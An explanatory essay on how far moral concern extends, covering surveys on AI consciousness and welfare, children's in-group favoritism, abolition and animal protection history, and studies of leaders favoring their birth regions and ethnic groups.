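Future people will be able to suffer, but it is unsettled whether AI systems can. Much of the disagreement is about consciousness, the capacity to have experiences of any kind. To deserve moral concern, a conscious system might also need to be sentient, meaning that some of its experiences feel good or bad. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the view, called sentientism, that a being without such feelings has no welfare to protect. Other philosophers would extend moral concern to any conscious being, and others think moral standing has little to do with consciousness.

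In 2023, Patrick Butlin and colleagues checked AI systems for features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. They concluded that no system at the time met the criteria, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). They also saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that would, according to *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). AI has advanced a great deal since then, but experts still disagree. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argue that, on major theories of wellbeing, some existing systems have wellbeing even if they are not conscious.

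More tests may not settle whether AI systems are conscious. Naaman and Pasquale (2026) point out in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* that someone has to interpret any test, and people can dispute whether what it detects is experience. Mistakes in either direction could be serious. If AI systems can suffer and people deny it, the harm could be enormous, because companies can cheaply make many copies of them. If they can't suffer but people believe they can, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) warns that this could waste resources and make dangerous systems harder to control.

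### What people would grant an AI system

Surveys can avoid some of this uncertainty by asking how people would treat an AI system if it had experiences. Dreksler and colleagues asked their 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers this question in May 2024. The table shows how many agreed that society should protect the welfare of each group for its own sake.

| Group | US public | AI researchers |
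|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 98% |
| Animals | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 91% | 90% |
| Businesses and other organizations | 49% | 47% |
| AI with subjective experience | 43% | 46% |
| AI without subjective experience | 22% | 12% |

Public support for protecting AI roughly doubled when respondents were asked to assume that the AI had subjective experience, but it was still 48 points lower than support for protecting animals. This gap looks like an equivalent of speciesism for minds made of different material, but there are other possible explanations. Some respondents may not have believed that an AI system could have experiences. The survey defined subjective experience to include perception as well as pleasure and pain, so others may have imagined a system that could see but not suffer. Perceived danger may also have lowered support, since 59 percent of the public thought that such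 systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI.

The public was much more willing to give duties than rights to AI systems with subjective experience. Seventy-seven percent thought such a system should be accountable for its actions, but only 48 percent thought the law should protect it from harm and mistreatment, and 36 percent would grant it some civil and political rights.

The median member of the public would need to be 67 percent confident that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. The median estimate of the chance that such systems existed was 5 percent for 2024, 30 percent for 2034 and 60 percent for 2100. A person who held these median views would give AI systems no consideration at any point this century. This is a demanding standard, because even a 10 percent chance that a being can suffer would be a reason not to hurt it when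 the harm is easy to avoid.

### The AIMS surveys

The longest series on this subject is the Sentience Institute's US survey, Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). In the first wave, in late 2021, 75 percent of 1,232 adults thought that sentient AI systems deserve respect, while 48 percent thought that they belong in the moral circle. Some people may regard respect as ordinary politeness, which doesn't require believing that the system's interests matter. By 2023, about one in five thought that some AI was already sentient, and 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024).

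In the 2024 wave, which the institute published in February 2026, 17 percent of 1,099 adults believed that sentient AI existed, 45 percent did not, and 38 percent were unsure. Pauketat and colleagues also found that 66 percent of those with an opinion supported a ban on developing it, up from 58 percent in 2021. A ban could appeal both to people who fear sentient AI and to those who want to spare it from suffering, so this result is weak evidence about moral concern. The institute ran another wave in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no results from it.

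Support for a ban also depends on how researchers ask. In Dreksler and colleagues' public sample, 31 percent agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, less than half the share in AIMS. Their survey offered a neutral answer, which 21 percent chose, but even among those who took a side, only about 43 percent supported a ban. Many people have probably not thought much about the question and may answer differently from one survey to the next.

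Results also depend on how participants are recruited. Pauketat and colleagues gave the 2024 survey to a second sample of 1,510 Americans from Prolific, a website that psychologists often use to find participants. The Prolific sample knew more about AI but showed less moral concern for it. Differences in characteristics such as age, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4 percent of this gap, so researchers can't easily correct for it. Law and colleagues also used Prolific for their American studies of future people, and it is unclear whether their averages would hold for the whole country.

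### How people treat machines

Conduct toward AI is harder to judge than conduct toward animals, because nobody knows whether being rude to a chatbot or deleting it does any harm. Experimenters can at least compare how people treat a machine and a human in the same situation, as Jurgis Karpus and colleagues did with games in which participants could cooperate with a partner or exploit it. Americans exploited AI partners more than human ones and felt less guilty about it, while people in Japan treated the two much more alike. The Japanese participants may have been following a habit of behaving decently toward any partner, rather than acting on a belief that the machines could suffer. Still, the difference suggests that the American surveys are a poor guide to attitudes elsewhere.

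Self-interest could also influence beliefs about AI minds, as it seems to with cows. People who profit from the work of AI systems have a motive to conclude that the systems feel nothing, while people who are attached to an AI companion have a motive to conclude the opposite. Companies can also influence these beliefs. *Alignment Is Not Enough* summarizes an experiment with 1,163 people in which four features made participants give an AI system more moral consideration: a physical body, helpful behavior, making its own decisions and expressing emotion. A manufacturer can add or remove most of these features at will, but having or lacking them doesn't establish whether a system can suffer.

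## How moral concern changes in childhood and over history

A survey of adults can show how widely people care, but not whether their concern could have been wider or narrower. Psychologists can investigate this by comparing children of different ages, and historians by comparing centuries. According to Singer's theory, people start out caring only about those close to them, and reasoning then widens their concern. If so, small children should care mainly about family and friends, and their concern should widen as they learn to reason. A society's concern should also widen as its members work through moral arguments.

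### Favoritism at age five

Children favor their own groups from an early age. Dunham, Baron and Carey (2011), in *Consequences of "Minimal" Group Affiliations in Children*, adapted Tajfel's experiments for five-year-olds. Each of 33 children chose one of an experimenter's closed hands, found a red or blue coin in it, and put on a T-shirt of that color. The children then rated, on a six-point scale, how much they liked strangers their own age photographed in red and blue shirts. The average rating was 4.3 for strangers wearing the child's own color and 3.8 for the others. When the children handed out coins, 58 percent favored their own color and 21 percent favored the other.

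The effect weakened in a second experiment, with 43 children, in which the researchers mentioned the color of the shirts but never spoke of a "group." The children still leaned toward their own color, but the differences in liking and in coins were small enough to be chance. In both experiments, the children thought that strangers of either color were about equally likely to have done something bad, such as taking money without asking, so five-year-olds could favor their own group without having a low opinion of outsiders.

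Straka, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes*, ran a similar test with 716 American children aged four to six, several times the usual sample. The children liked their own group more, but only slightly (*d* = 0.22), and older children showed a stronger bias. Black children, taken alone, showed no significant bias, but they also didn't differ significantly from white children, so the study is weak evidence of a racial difference. Children with a stronger preference for their own sticker color did not have a stronger preference for their own race. Racial prejudice may therefore have other sources, such as noticing which groups have higher status. Crocetti (2021), in *Development of prejudice*, cites a meta-analysis in which ethnic, racial and national prejudice peaked between the ages of five and seven, fell slightly by ten and showed no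 age trend in adolescence.

Experimenters have mostly failed to find favoritism toward arbitrary groups in children under five. *Minimal group preferences in young preschoolers* reports that three-year-olds preferred a puppet with hair like their own, but not one wearing the same sticker as them. By school age, the bias is hard to remove. In *Minimal but meaningful*, Yang and Dunham stressed to children aged five to eight that the grouping was arbitrary, and the children still shared more with their own group.

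The late start could mean that favoritism toward arbitrary groups develops with age without being learned, or that children learn it once adults start sorting them into classes and teams. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Sharing sweets with schoolmates and outsiders

Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008), in *Egalitarianism in young children*, tested whether children favor their own group when sharing requires a sacrifice. They let 229 Swiss children aged three to eight either keep two sweets or split them with an anonymous child. At three and four, only 9 percent shared with a child from their own playschool. By seven and eight, 45 percent shared with a schoolmate, but only 12 percent shared with a child from another school. The older children were much more generous, but almost all of the increase went to children from their own group.

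Another version of the game comes close to distinguishing children who care slightly about their partner from those who don't care at all. The child got one sweet either way and decided only whether the partner got one too. Children who didn't care would choose at random and give the partner a sweet half the time. Among the seven- and eight-year-olds, 78 percent gave one to a schoolmate. The rate for outsiders was about 15 to 20 points lower, or roughly 60 percent. Many of these children must have cared very little about outsiders, and a few may have enjoyed leaving them with nothing.

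Fehr and colleagues note that generosity and favoritism emerge together, as expected if the two evolved together through war. But Swiss children also start school during these years, and their teachers reward sharing with classmates and seldom mention other schools. The pattern is different where adults teach children to share with another group. In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) studied two villages in the Republic of the Congo where BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers trade food and labor. They expected children to learn the rules for sharing within their own ethnic group first, but judging by a similar game with candy, children learned the rules for both groups in middle childhood.

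### When older children expect less

Children's opinions about who ought to help, however, can narrow with age. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which children of about five to seven recognized wider duties than older children and adults did. In one study, children in five countries heard about a child who was hungry or had fallen, and about a bystander who was the child's parent, a friend or a stranger. The youngest children in every country thought all three had to help. By about ten, children in the United States and Germany thought only the parent did. Older children in India and Japan generally still included friends and strangers, and older children in Uganda did so even more than younger ones there.

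People also prioritize humans over animals more as they grow up. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) told 207 American children and 222 adults that two boats were sinking and that they could save only one. Participants could choose a boat or say that they couldn't decide. The table shows some of the choices.

| Who is on the two boats | Children aged 5 to 9 | Adults |
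|---|---|---|
| One human, one dog | 35% save the human, 28% the dog | 85% save the human, 8% the dog |
| One human, one pig | 57% save the human, 18% the pig | 93% save the human, 3% the pig |
| One human, 100 dogs | 71% save the dogs | 61% save the human |

Wilks and colleagues write in their abstract that "almost all" adults put one human ahead of 100 dogs, which overstates the 61 percent in their results. The gap between children and adults is still very large. It also appeared when the researchers asked a smaller sample what a man who always does the right thing would do, so the children were not just showing that they like dogs.

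Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so different beliefs about animal minds don't explain the gap. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested this further with a story in which magical snow made some humans and monkeys clever and others dull. Children in the United States and Spain were less inclined than adults to save the human, however intelligent the human and the monkey were. The change probably comes in adolescence, because Wilks and colleagues found no trend between the ages of five and nine. They suspect that young people absorb the view that humans are special as they learn how farms and laboratories treat animals.

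### Is a narrow circle innate?

These findings suggest that, if anything, American children learn from the adults around them that strangers and animals matter less. They are evidence against the simple idea that children start out selfish and tribal and reason their way to wider concern.

But the studies don't show that children start out with broad moral concern and lose it as they grow up. When older American children said that a bystander didn't have to help, they often explained that everyone gets to choose what to do. That is a belief about duty in general, and a child who holds it may care about strangers as much as before. Older children also thought that someone who helped a stranger was nicer than someone who helped a friend, whereas younger children saw no difference. The older children may have learned to distinguish, as adults do, between what people must do and what is good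 but not required, and may also have learned that people have special duties to family.

Younger children may also find it easier to demand help because they don't yet understand how much it can require. A five-year-old who believes that everybody must help everybody probably hasn't considered that this includes eight billion people. Marshall and colleagues raise this possibility and add that studies of behavior have had mixed results. A child can sincerely think that strangers should help each other and still not share. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment with three- and five-year-olds from seven cultures. In four of those cultures, the most common choice was to keep all the food.

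The result can also depend on which part of the moral circle researchers look at. A team at the University of Queensland (2018) had 151 children aged ten and under sort 24 people, animals and things by how much they cared about them, and concluded that the circle becomes more inclusive with age. Marshall and colleagues cite the same research as evidence of narrowing, because four-year-olds put more animals at the center and ten-year-olds put more people there. Both conclusions can be right if older children care at least a little about more things but reserve the center for humans.

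The differences between countries are the best evidence that the breadth of moral concern isn't fixed. American and Ugandan children gave similar answers at five and very different ones at ten, so something they learned in between must have mattered. The similar answers at five aren't necessarily innate, because parents and teachers everywhere tell small children to be kind to everyone. These studies also don't test Singer's claim about reason very directly, because it mostly concerns arguments that adults pursue over generations, and few ten-year-olds have heard them.

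### The historical claim

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer wrote that altruism had broadened from family and tribe to nation and race, and that people were beginning to recognize obligations to all human beings. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a longer empirical case in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), using figures on the decline of homicide, judicial torture and war. He also described a series of "rights revolutions" on behalf of ethnic minorities, women, children, gay people and animals. He credits strong governments, trade, the spread of reading and the "escalator of reason", an image he borrowed from Singer. The idea is that people who start reasoning to defend their own interests may have to follow the argument further than they intended.

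The abolition of slavery and the legal protection of animals are among the best-known examples of this claim. They are useful for testing it because enslaved people, unlike animals, could speak, organize and fight for themselves.

### Abolition

Most large societies allowed slavery for thousands of years. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law ending slavery in most of its colonies. Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, in 1888, and Mauritania was the last in the world, in 1981. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated in 2022 that 28 million people were still in forced labor, but governments no longer defend the ownership of human beings, as many once openly did.

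Abolition also required sacrifices from people who were not enslaved. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year for 60 years. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7 percent of theirs in foreign aid, and most give less. A public that gave Africans no weight would hardly have paid so much. But Kaufmann and Pape doubt that concern for all humanity was the main motive. Many of the campaigners were Protestants who wanted to cleanse their own country of sin, and they held enough votes in a divided Parliament to get their way.

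The terms of the 1833 Slavery Abolition Act also suggest that Parliament gave little weight to the interests of enslaved people. It paid slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. Most of those people had to go on working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838.

Reasoning changed some minds. Thomas Clarkson began to study slavery in 1785 for a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He won, found that he believed his own argument, and spent much of his life campaigning against slavery. But slaveholders had arguments too, from Aristotle's claim that some people are slaves by nature to the elaborate defenses that Southern writers published in the decades before the American Civil War. Reasoning alone doesn't explain why the arguments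 against slavery prevailed after so many centuries.

Trade may also have widened moral concern. The historian Thomas Haskell argued in the 1980s that long-distance commerce led people to keep promises to strangers and think about the remote effects of their actions, which made them feel responsible for distant suffering. That may help explain why abolitionism developed in commercial Britain. But traders also shipped about 12.5 million captives from Africa, and the demand for cotton helped raise the number of enslaved people in the United States from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Trade seems to widen concern for trading partners more reliably than for people who are bought and sold.

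Enslaved people also helped bring about abolition by revolting. A revolt that began in 1791 in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, led French officials there to declare emancipation in 1793, and the government in Paris extended it to the other colonies a year later. In Jamaica, as many as 60,000 enslaved people joined an uprising in the winter of 1831–32, and Parliament passed its abolition law the following year. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), argues that such resistance changed moral beliefs as well as making slavery harder to maintain. She argues that people with power over others tend to reason in their own favor and often notice the mistake only when their victims challenge them. If so, even a ruler who is willing to reflect may miss such mistakes when no one can challenge him.

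Institutions turned these pressures into law. Parliament received petitions with more than a million signatures in 1833, and a reform the year before had removed many of the seats that slave owners and their allies controlled. Living under democracy is also tentatively linked to universalism, which suggests that institutions may shape feeling too. Abolition probably needed several of these causes at once, and a single case can't show how much each contributed.

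### Animals in law and on farms

Animals can't revolt, petition or trade, so if moral concern has expanded mainly because of pressure from the excluded, animals should have gained much less than enslaved people did. If it has expanded mainly through reasoning, animals might be only somewhat behind.

Animals have steadily gained legal protection. In 1822 Britain made it a crime to treat cattle, horses and sheep cruelly, and in 1835 it outlawed bull-baiting and cockfighting. Most rich countries now have similar laws. The European Union describes animals as sentient beings in its main treaty, and since 2012 it has banned the barest type of cage for hens.

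Over the same period, farming became industrial. People now kill roughly ten times as many land animals for food each year as in the early 1960s, while the human population has not quite tripled. The law often allows this. The main federal animal welfare law in the United States doesn't cover animals raised for food, and many states exempt common farming practices from their cruelty laws. The government also doesn't apply the federal humane slaughter law to chickens, which make up more than nine in ten of the land animals killed for food in the country.

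Two centuries of growing legal concern for animals were too weak to stop people from hurting far more of them once factory farming made this cheap. This doesn't prove that people care less about animals than they used to, because farmers in 1800 might well have kept thousands of hens in a shed if they had known how to keep them alive indoors. Legislators mostly banned cruelty that few voters benefited from, such as setting dogs on bulls, and allowed cruelty that made food cheaper. This fits the view that gains in moral concern depend heavily on pressure from those excluded. Reasoning and sympathy can still achieve something without that pressure, as they did in the campaign against cages for hens.

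### Safety and threat

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people inherited a capacity to develop either a tribal or an inclusive morality, depending on their surroundings. They reject the argument that evolution made humans tribal and that inclusive morality therefore can't go much further. Some water fleas have a similar flexibility, growing a protective spine or helmet only if they detect chemicals from predators while young.

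According to Buchanan and Powell, people narrow their moral concern when they detect conditions that would have made strangers dangerous to early humans, such as infectious disease, violent attack, competition for scarce resources, and a lack of institutions that would let groups cooperate. Where these dangers are rare, people can extend concern to those who can neither help nor hurt them, and moral reasoning can influence how they treat outsiders. When the dangers return, concern narrows again. People respond to what they believe about outsiders, so a leader can also narrow their concern with propaganda that describes a minority as vermin or carriers of disease.

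This theory explains why progress came late and why it can reverse, but the evidence for it is mixed. Insecurity and poor institutions predicted favoritism in Hruschka and Henrich's comparison, but disease and weak government did not predict it in the 42-nation experiment. The bystander study also fits the theory poorly, because older children recognized fewer duties to strangers in the rich and fairly safe United States and Germany, and more in much poorer Uganda. People who can't rely on the state may have better reason to teach children that everyone must help.

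Some of the major steps toward abolition also came in wartime. Britain banned its slave trade during its wars with Napoleon. The French officials who freed the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue needed soldiers to fight Spain and Britain. Lincoln's emancipation order of 1863 opened the Union army to Black recruits, about 180,000 of whom served. A threat from one group can evidently widen concern for another if its members are useful as allies. Factory farming, meanwhile, spread first in some of the safest and richest societies in history. In Buchanan and Powell's theory, safety makes inclusion possible but does not guarantee it. This fits these cases but also makes the theory harder to refute.

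### Reversals

Gains have often been temporary. Napoleon restored slavery in several French colonies in 1802, eight years after France abolished it, and it lasted there until 1848. In Louisiana, more than 130,000 Black men were registered to vote in 1896. The state then adopted a new constitution designed to exclude them, and by 1904 only about 1,300 were still registered, though there had been no war or epidemic.

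Germany had an educated population and a strong tradition of moral philosophy when the Nazis came to power in 1933. In November of that year, their government passed one of the strictest animal protection laws in the world. An earlier decree on slaughter was partly a means of attacking Jewish religious practice, but the November law covered much more than slaughter. The same government took away the citizenship rights of German Jews in 1935 and began murdering Europe's Jews systematically in 1941. A government can therefore extend moral concern to some beings while withdrawing it from others, and someone who looked only at the treatment of animals would see 1933 as a year of progress.

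### Choosing the cases

Critics of the claim that moral concern has widened over history say that its supporters pick only the groups that gained concern as examples. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Narrowing Circle* lists beings that many societies once took seriously and modern Western ones mostly don't, including gods, ancestors and sacred animals. People in many places fed their dead, consulted them and kept promises to them at real expense. Singer could reply that people dropped gods and ancestors because they stopped believing that such beings could be helped or harmed, which is a change in factual belief. This reply is good for gods but weaker for the dead, whose wishes some people still think worth respecting.

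How much progress a history shows also depends on its starting date. Slavery had largely disappeared from England and much of northwestern Europe by about 1300. Europeans then built a new and unusually harsh system in the Americas, in which slavery was hereditary and tied to race. The Atlantic trade peaked in the late 18th century, just as the campaign against it began. A history of slavery in the British Empire that starts in 1780 therefore shows a steep improvement, while one that starts in 1500 shows nearly three centuries in which Europeans excluded millions more people from their concern, then several decades in which they partly reversed this.

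## What rulers do for their own region and ethnic group

Most of the evidence about favoritism comes from people with little power. Someone who divides an imaginary $1,000 evenly might act differently with a national budget, and people who win high office may have different personalities from other people. Leaders also have good reason to claim they govern for the whole country. Economists therefore look at where roads, subsidies and electric lights appear when the leadership changes, rather than at what leaders say.

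### Measuring favoritism from space

Many developing countries have no reliable figures for income by region, so researchers use satellite measurements of the light that shops, hospitals, streetlights and homes with electricity give off at night. *Ethnic Favoritism* (De Luca, Hodler and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. US Air Force weather satellites record the light in the evening, during the dark half of the lunar cycle and in seasons when the sun sets early. A US government agency removes observations affected by clouds or by the northern and southern lights, and sets readings that look like fires to zero. Each patch of less than a square kilometer gets a brightness from 0 to 63 for the year, and researchers average the patches in a region.

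When a region's light at night grows by 10 percent, its output typically grows by about 3 percent, so economists use changes in light to estimate changes in output. Light reflects many policies at once, from road building to tax cuts, and a president can't falsify the readings. But some poor regions are too dim for satellite sensors to detect, and the readings can't separate a palace's light from a hospital's. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), gave his remote home town of Gbadolite a $100 million palace complex and an airport that could handle Concorde. He also gave it the country's best water, electricity and medical services.

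### Leaders' birth regions

To find out how typical Mobutu was, Hodler and Raschky studied 38,427 regions in 126 countries from 1992 to 2009 (*Regional Favoritism*, 2014). Because leaders may come from places that were always rich, the researchers compared each region when someone born there led the country with the same region when nobody born there did. They also adjusted for changes that affected the whole country in a given year. If nighttime light grew by 9 percent in the new leader's region and by 5 percent elsewhere in the country, they would attribute about 4 percent to the leader.

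Hodler and Raschky found no sign that regions were already becoming brighter before they gained a leader, as we would expect if regions produced presidents because they were booming.

Hodler and Raschky found that having a leader in office made the leader's birth region about 4 percent brighter at night on average, which corresponds to about 1 percent more output. The increases were about 30 percent for light and 9 percent for output in countries with weak political institutions, and about 11 and 3 percent in the countries with the least schooling. Favoritism was strongest in countries with both weak institutions and poor education. Foreign aid and oil money increased it in weakly governed countries but not in better-governed ones.

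Leaders needed a few years in office before their regions gained much, and the gains accelerated after about 12 years. Most democratic constitutions force a leader out around then, so Hodler and Raschky recommend enforcing term limits. But rulers who last 12 years may have been more inclined to favoritism, or better at it, from the start.

Later studies mostly confirm the basic result. Düben, Hodler and Raschky (2026), in *Regional Favoritism*, repeated the analysis with new data and many more countries and years. They again found that leaders' birth regions were brighter, with larger effects where institutions were undemocratic, education was poor and the population was ethnically diverse. *Favoritism and firms* (2025) uses surveys of up to about 150,000 businesses in low- and middle-income countries. Firms near a leader's birthplace had about 14 percent higher sales during the leader's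 term, and they had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. *Favoritism by the Governing Elite* reports that ministers' birthplaces were also brighter, by about 9 percent, mostly because of large effects in Africa. The researchers found no evidence that people moving there explained the increase.

Bora (2025), in *Birthplace Favoritism Revisited*, also confirmed the original result but disagreed about its timing. Using better satellite images from 2012 to 2025, Bora found that favoritism began as soon as a leader took office and persisted after the leader left, whereas Hodler and Raschky had found that it began after a delay and did not persist. Bora also found that leaders' birth regions gained a further advantage when the Covid-19 pandemic began. This advantage remained when Bora controlled for population density, because these regions tend to be densely populated and the pandemic may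 have affected such places differently. It also remained when Bora compared these regions with those that had produced earlier leaders. The pandemic advantage was concentrated in countries with weaker democratic institutions.

*Geography Development and Power* reports no significant favoritism by heads of the executive in Latin America and the Caribbean, a region where many people regard presidents as powerful and favoritism as common. A small effect could still exist there, but the result is a reason not to assume that a worldwide average applies to each continent.

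### Kenyan roads under the same president

It is hard to separate the effect of democracy from the effects of wealth and other differences when comparing countries. Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Democracy*, avoided much of this problem by studying one country that changed its political system twice, each time under a sitting president who stayed in office.

Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, led Kenya from independence in 1963 and banned the main opposition party in 1969. When he died in 1978, his vice president, Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, took over and continued one-party rule. Moi legalized opposition parties after foreign donors suspended aid, and held multiparty elections in 1992. He stayed in power until 2002, when Mwai Kibaki, a Kikuyu, won the presidential election.

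Kenya also suits this kind of study because colonial officials drew its districts along ethnic lines. Of the 41 districts, 7 were mainly Kikuyu and 6 mainly Kalenjin, so a record of which districts got roads is a fairly good guide to which ethnic groups got them. Roads took up about 15 percent of the government's development budget, and the president's office controlled where they went.

In the 1960s, Kenya's Kikuyu districts received about as much road money per person as the country as a whole. After Kenyatta banned the opposition, they received more than twice the national average. Their share fell when he died, while spending in Kalenjin districts rose from about half the national average to nearly three times it. After 1992, the Kalenjin advantage gradually shrank, although Moi was still president. All the other ethnic groups, about 70 percent of the population, together got less than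 the national average in each of the 23 years of autocracy.

The table shows how much more a district received when it shared the president's ethnicity, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as population, cash crops and distance from Nairobi. A value of 1 means an extra amount equal to the national average per person.

| Measure | Extra under autocracy | Extra under democracy |
|---|---|---|
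| Spending on roads, 1963–2011 | 1.72 | 0.40 |
| Length of new paved roads, 1964–2002 | 4.26 | 1.88 |

Both estimates for democracy are small enough, given their uncertainty, that they could be due to chance. Burgess and colleagues therefore write that favoritism disappeared under democracy, which is a little too strong because the data are also compatible with substantial favoritism. For paved roads, the estimate ranges from slightly below zero to 1.88, depending on which other differences between districts the researchers control for. The evidence that favoritism was lower under democracy than under autocracy is much stronger than the evidence that it disappeared completely.

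The measurements of paved road come from Michelin maps, which French engineers made in Paris, so the result doesn't depend on Kenyan government accounts. To check whether the favored districts needed more roads, the researchers worked out where a planner interested only in trade would have built them. They ranked pairs of towns by their combined population divided by the distance between them, then assigned paved roads to the pairs in that order until they reached the total length that Kenya built. This hypothetical network did not favor the president's districts under either system.

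Moi's feelings about the Kalenjin are unlikely to have changed much in 1992, so the study is good evidence that constraints can limit how much a leader favors his own group. But Kenya switched between democracy and autocracy only once in each direction, and the second switch came at the end of the Cold War, when foreign donors were also watching the country more closely. De Luca and colleagues add that Eric Kramon and Daniel Posner found at best a very limited effect of democracy on ethnic favoritism in Kenyan schooling. Perhaps voters and journalists notice roads more easily than which children do well at school.

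### Ethnic favoritism around the world

De Luca and colleagues tested whether leaders elsewhere also favor their ethnic groups. They studied the years 1992 to 2013 using two maps of ethnic homelands, one based on languages and the other on a Soviet atlas, each covering about 140 countries. As in the study of birth regions, they compared each homeland when a member of its own group led the country with the same homeland when someone from another group did. The estimates therefore rely on the 45 to 52 countries, depending on the map, where the leader's ethnicity changed.

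Ethnic homelands were 7 to 8 percent brighter at night when a member of the group was in power, which corresponds to about 2 percent more output. They had not become brighter in the two years before the leader took office, and the advantage was gone two years after the leader left. Groups that spoke languages similar to the leader's also gained, so the advantage was larger, about 10 percent, when the comparison was with rule by someone from a linguistically distant group.

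About a quarter of the leaders were born outside their group's homeland, which helped the researchers separate loyalty to a group from loyalty to a birthplace. Homelands still gained when the researchers excluded leaders' birth regions, although with one of the two maps this result could be due to chance.

Ethnic favoritism was about as strong outside Africa as within it. It was not significantly weaker in richer or more democratic countries, and it seemed strongest in countries that mix democratic and autocratic features. These results conflict with the Kenyan result and with the finding that better institutions reduce favoritism toward birth regions. One possible explanation is that an ethnic group can supply enough votes to win an election, while a president's home district rarely can. Elections would then give leaders a reason to reward their ethnic group even as courts and newspapers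 make it harder to favor their home district.

The evidence from individual policies is mixed. De Luca and colleagues cite a study of 18 African countries that found widespread ethnic favoritism in infant mortality and education. Another study, of six African countries, found that the pattern varied greatly from one policy to the next. A group may benefit from education policy but lose out on health policy, so a study of one policy can exaggerate or miss favoritism. Night-time light is less vulnerable to this problem because it reflects the combined effect of many policies.

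### Affection, political survival or local knowledge

These records show that leaders favor their own region or ethnic group, but not why. Leaders might care more about these people, depend on their support, or know their needs better. The motive matters because a leader who no longer depended on their support would have one less reason to favor them, but might still do so out of greater concern for them.

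Burgess and colleagues show that a president can favor his own ethnic group without feeling any affection for it. In their model, the president wants only to keep as much tax money as possible, but he loses office if his own group abandons him. Institutions prevent any group from receiving more per person than θ times the national average. If θ is 1, he has to treat everyone alike. If θ is 3 and his group makes up 20 percent of the population, he can give that group three times the average, which leaves the other 80 percent with half the average (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1). His own group puts up with high taxes because it expects a president from the other group to take even more. It does better than the other group, but both do far worse than they would under an honest government. In this model, a president who needed nobody's support would have no reason to build roads for anyone, including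 his own group.

Real leaders seem to think about elections. De Luca and colleagues found more favoritism around elections for the top office. But leaders who could not run again because of term limits favored their group no less, which suggests that reelection was not the only motive. They may have felt affection for their group or wanted one of its members to succeed them.

Two European studies separate these motives better. *Sending the Pork Home* covers Italian towns from 1994 to 2006 and finds that the birth towns of members of parliament received larger grants per person. The effect came from members who represented a district other than the one they were born in. People in their birth towns could not vote for them, so reelection can't explain the grants, and some personal motive probably does.

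*Where and why do politicians send pork* (Fabre and Sangnier, 2025) compares French towns where ministers had been mayor with towns where they had lived as children. When a former mayor joined the government, the town's investment subsidies rose by 30 percent. Childhood towns did not benefit in the same way, so Fabre and Sangnier doubt that affection for childhood friends and family is the cause. They suggest that ministers may care about people they met as adults, or may want to keep a local base for their later careers.

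Former mayors also know which projects their towns need and how to apply for money. This knowledge could explain part of the French result, since it becomes more useful when the mayor joins the government, but it does not explain the larger effects elsewhere well. If leaders spent more at home because they knew how to spend it well, the whole country should gain, but *Favoritism and firms* estimates a small loss of national output. In Kenya, a planner who cared about trade would have built the roads elsewhere. Local knowledge also does not explain why Gbadolite got Concorde flights, which it did not need.

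Rulers probably favor their own group out of both affection and a desire to stay in power, in proportions that vary from place to place. Most of the evidence concerns unequal help rather than harm. Kenyans outside the president's group got fewer roads, but still got some. Moi may have cared a little about them, or he may have built those roads only to avoid trouble.

### What governments give to foreigners

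Foreign aid is a better test of how governments treat people they don't need than their treatment of neglected regions at home. People in a neglected region can vote, protest or rebel, but foreigners can't do any of these in the countries that decide how much aid to send them. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), the 34 mostly rich countries in its aid committee gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26 percent of their combined national income, down from 0.34 percent in 2024.

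Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1 percent, the largest annual drop on record, although the donors' economies grew. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent and accounted for three-quarters of the fall, but 26 of the 34 countries gave less than in 2024. Only Norway (1.03 percent), Luxembourg (0.99), Sweden (0.85) and Denmark (0.72) passed the United Nations target of 0.7 percent. The OECD expects a further fall of 5.8 percent in 2026.

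Even these figures overstate generosity to people abroad, because about 13 percent of the money was spent on refugees inside the donor countries. Strategic interests also influence where aid goes. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, including money from European Union institutions, much of which was loans. All of the world's least developed countries together received $28.1 billion.

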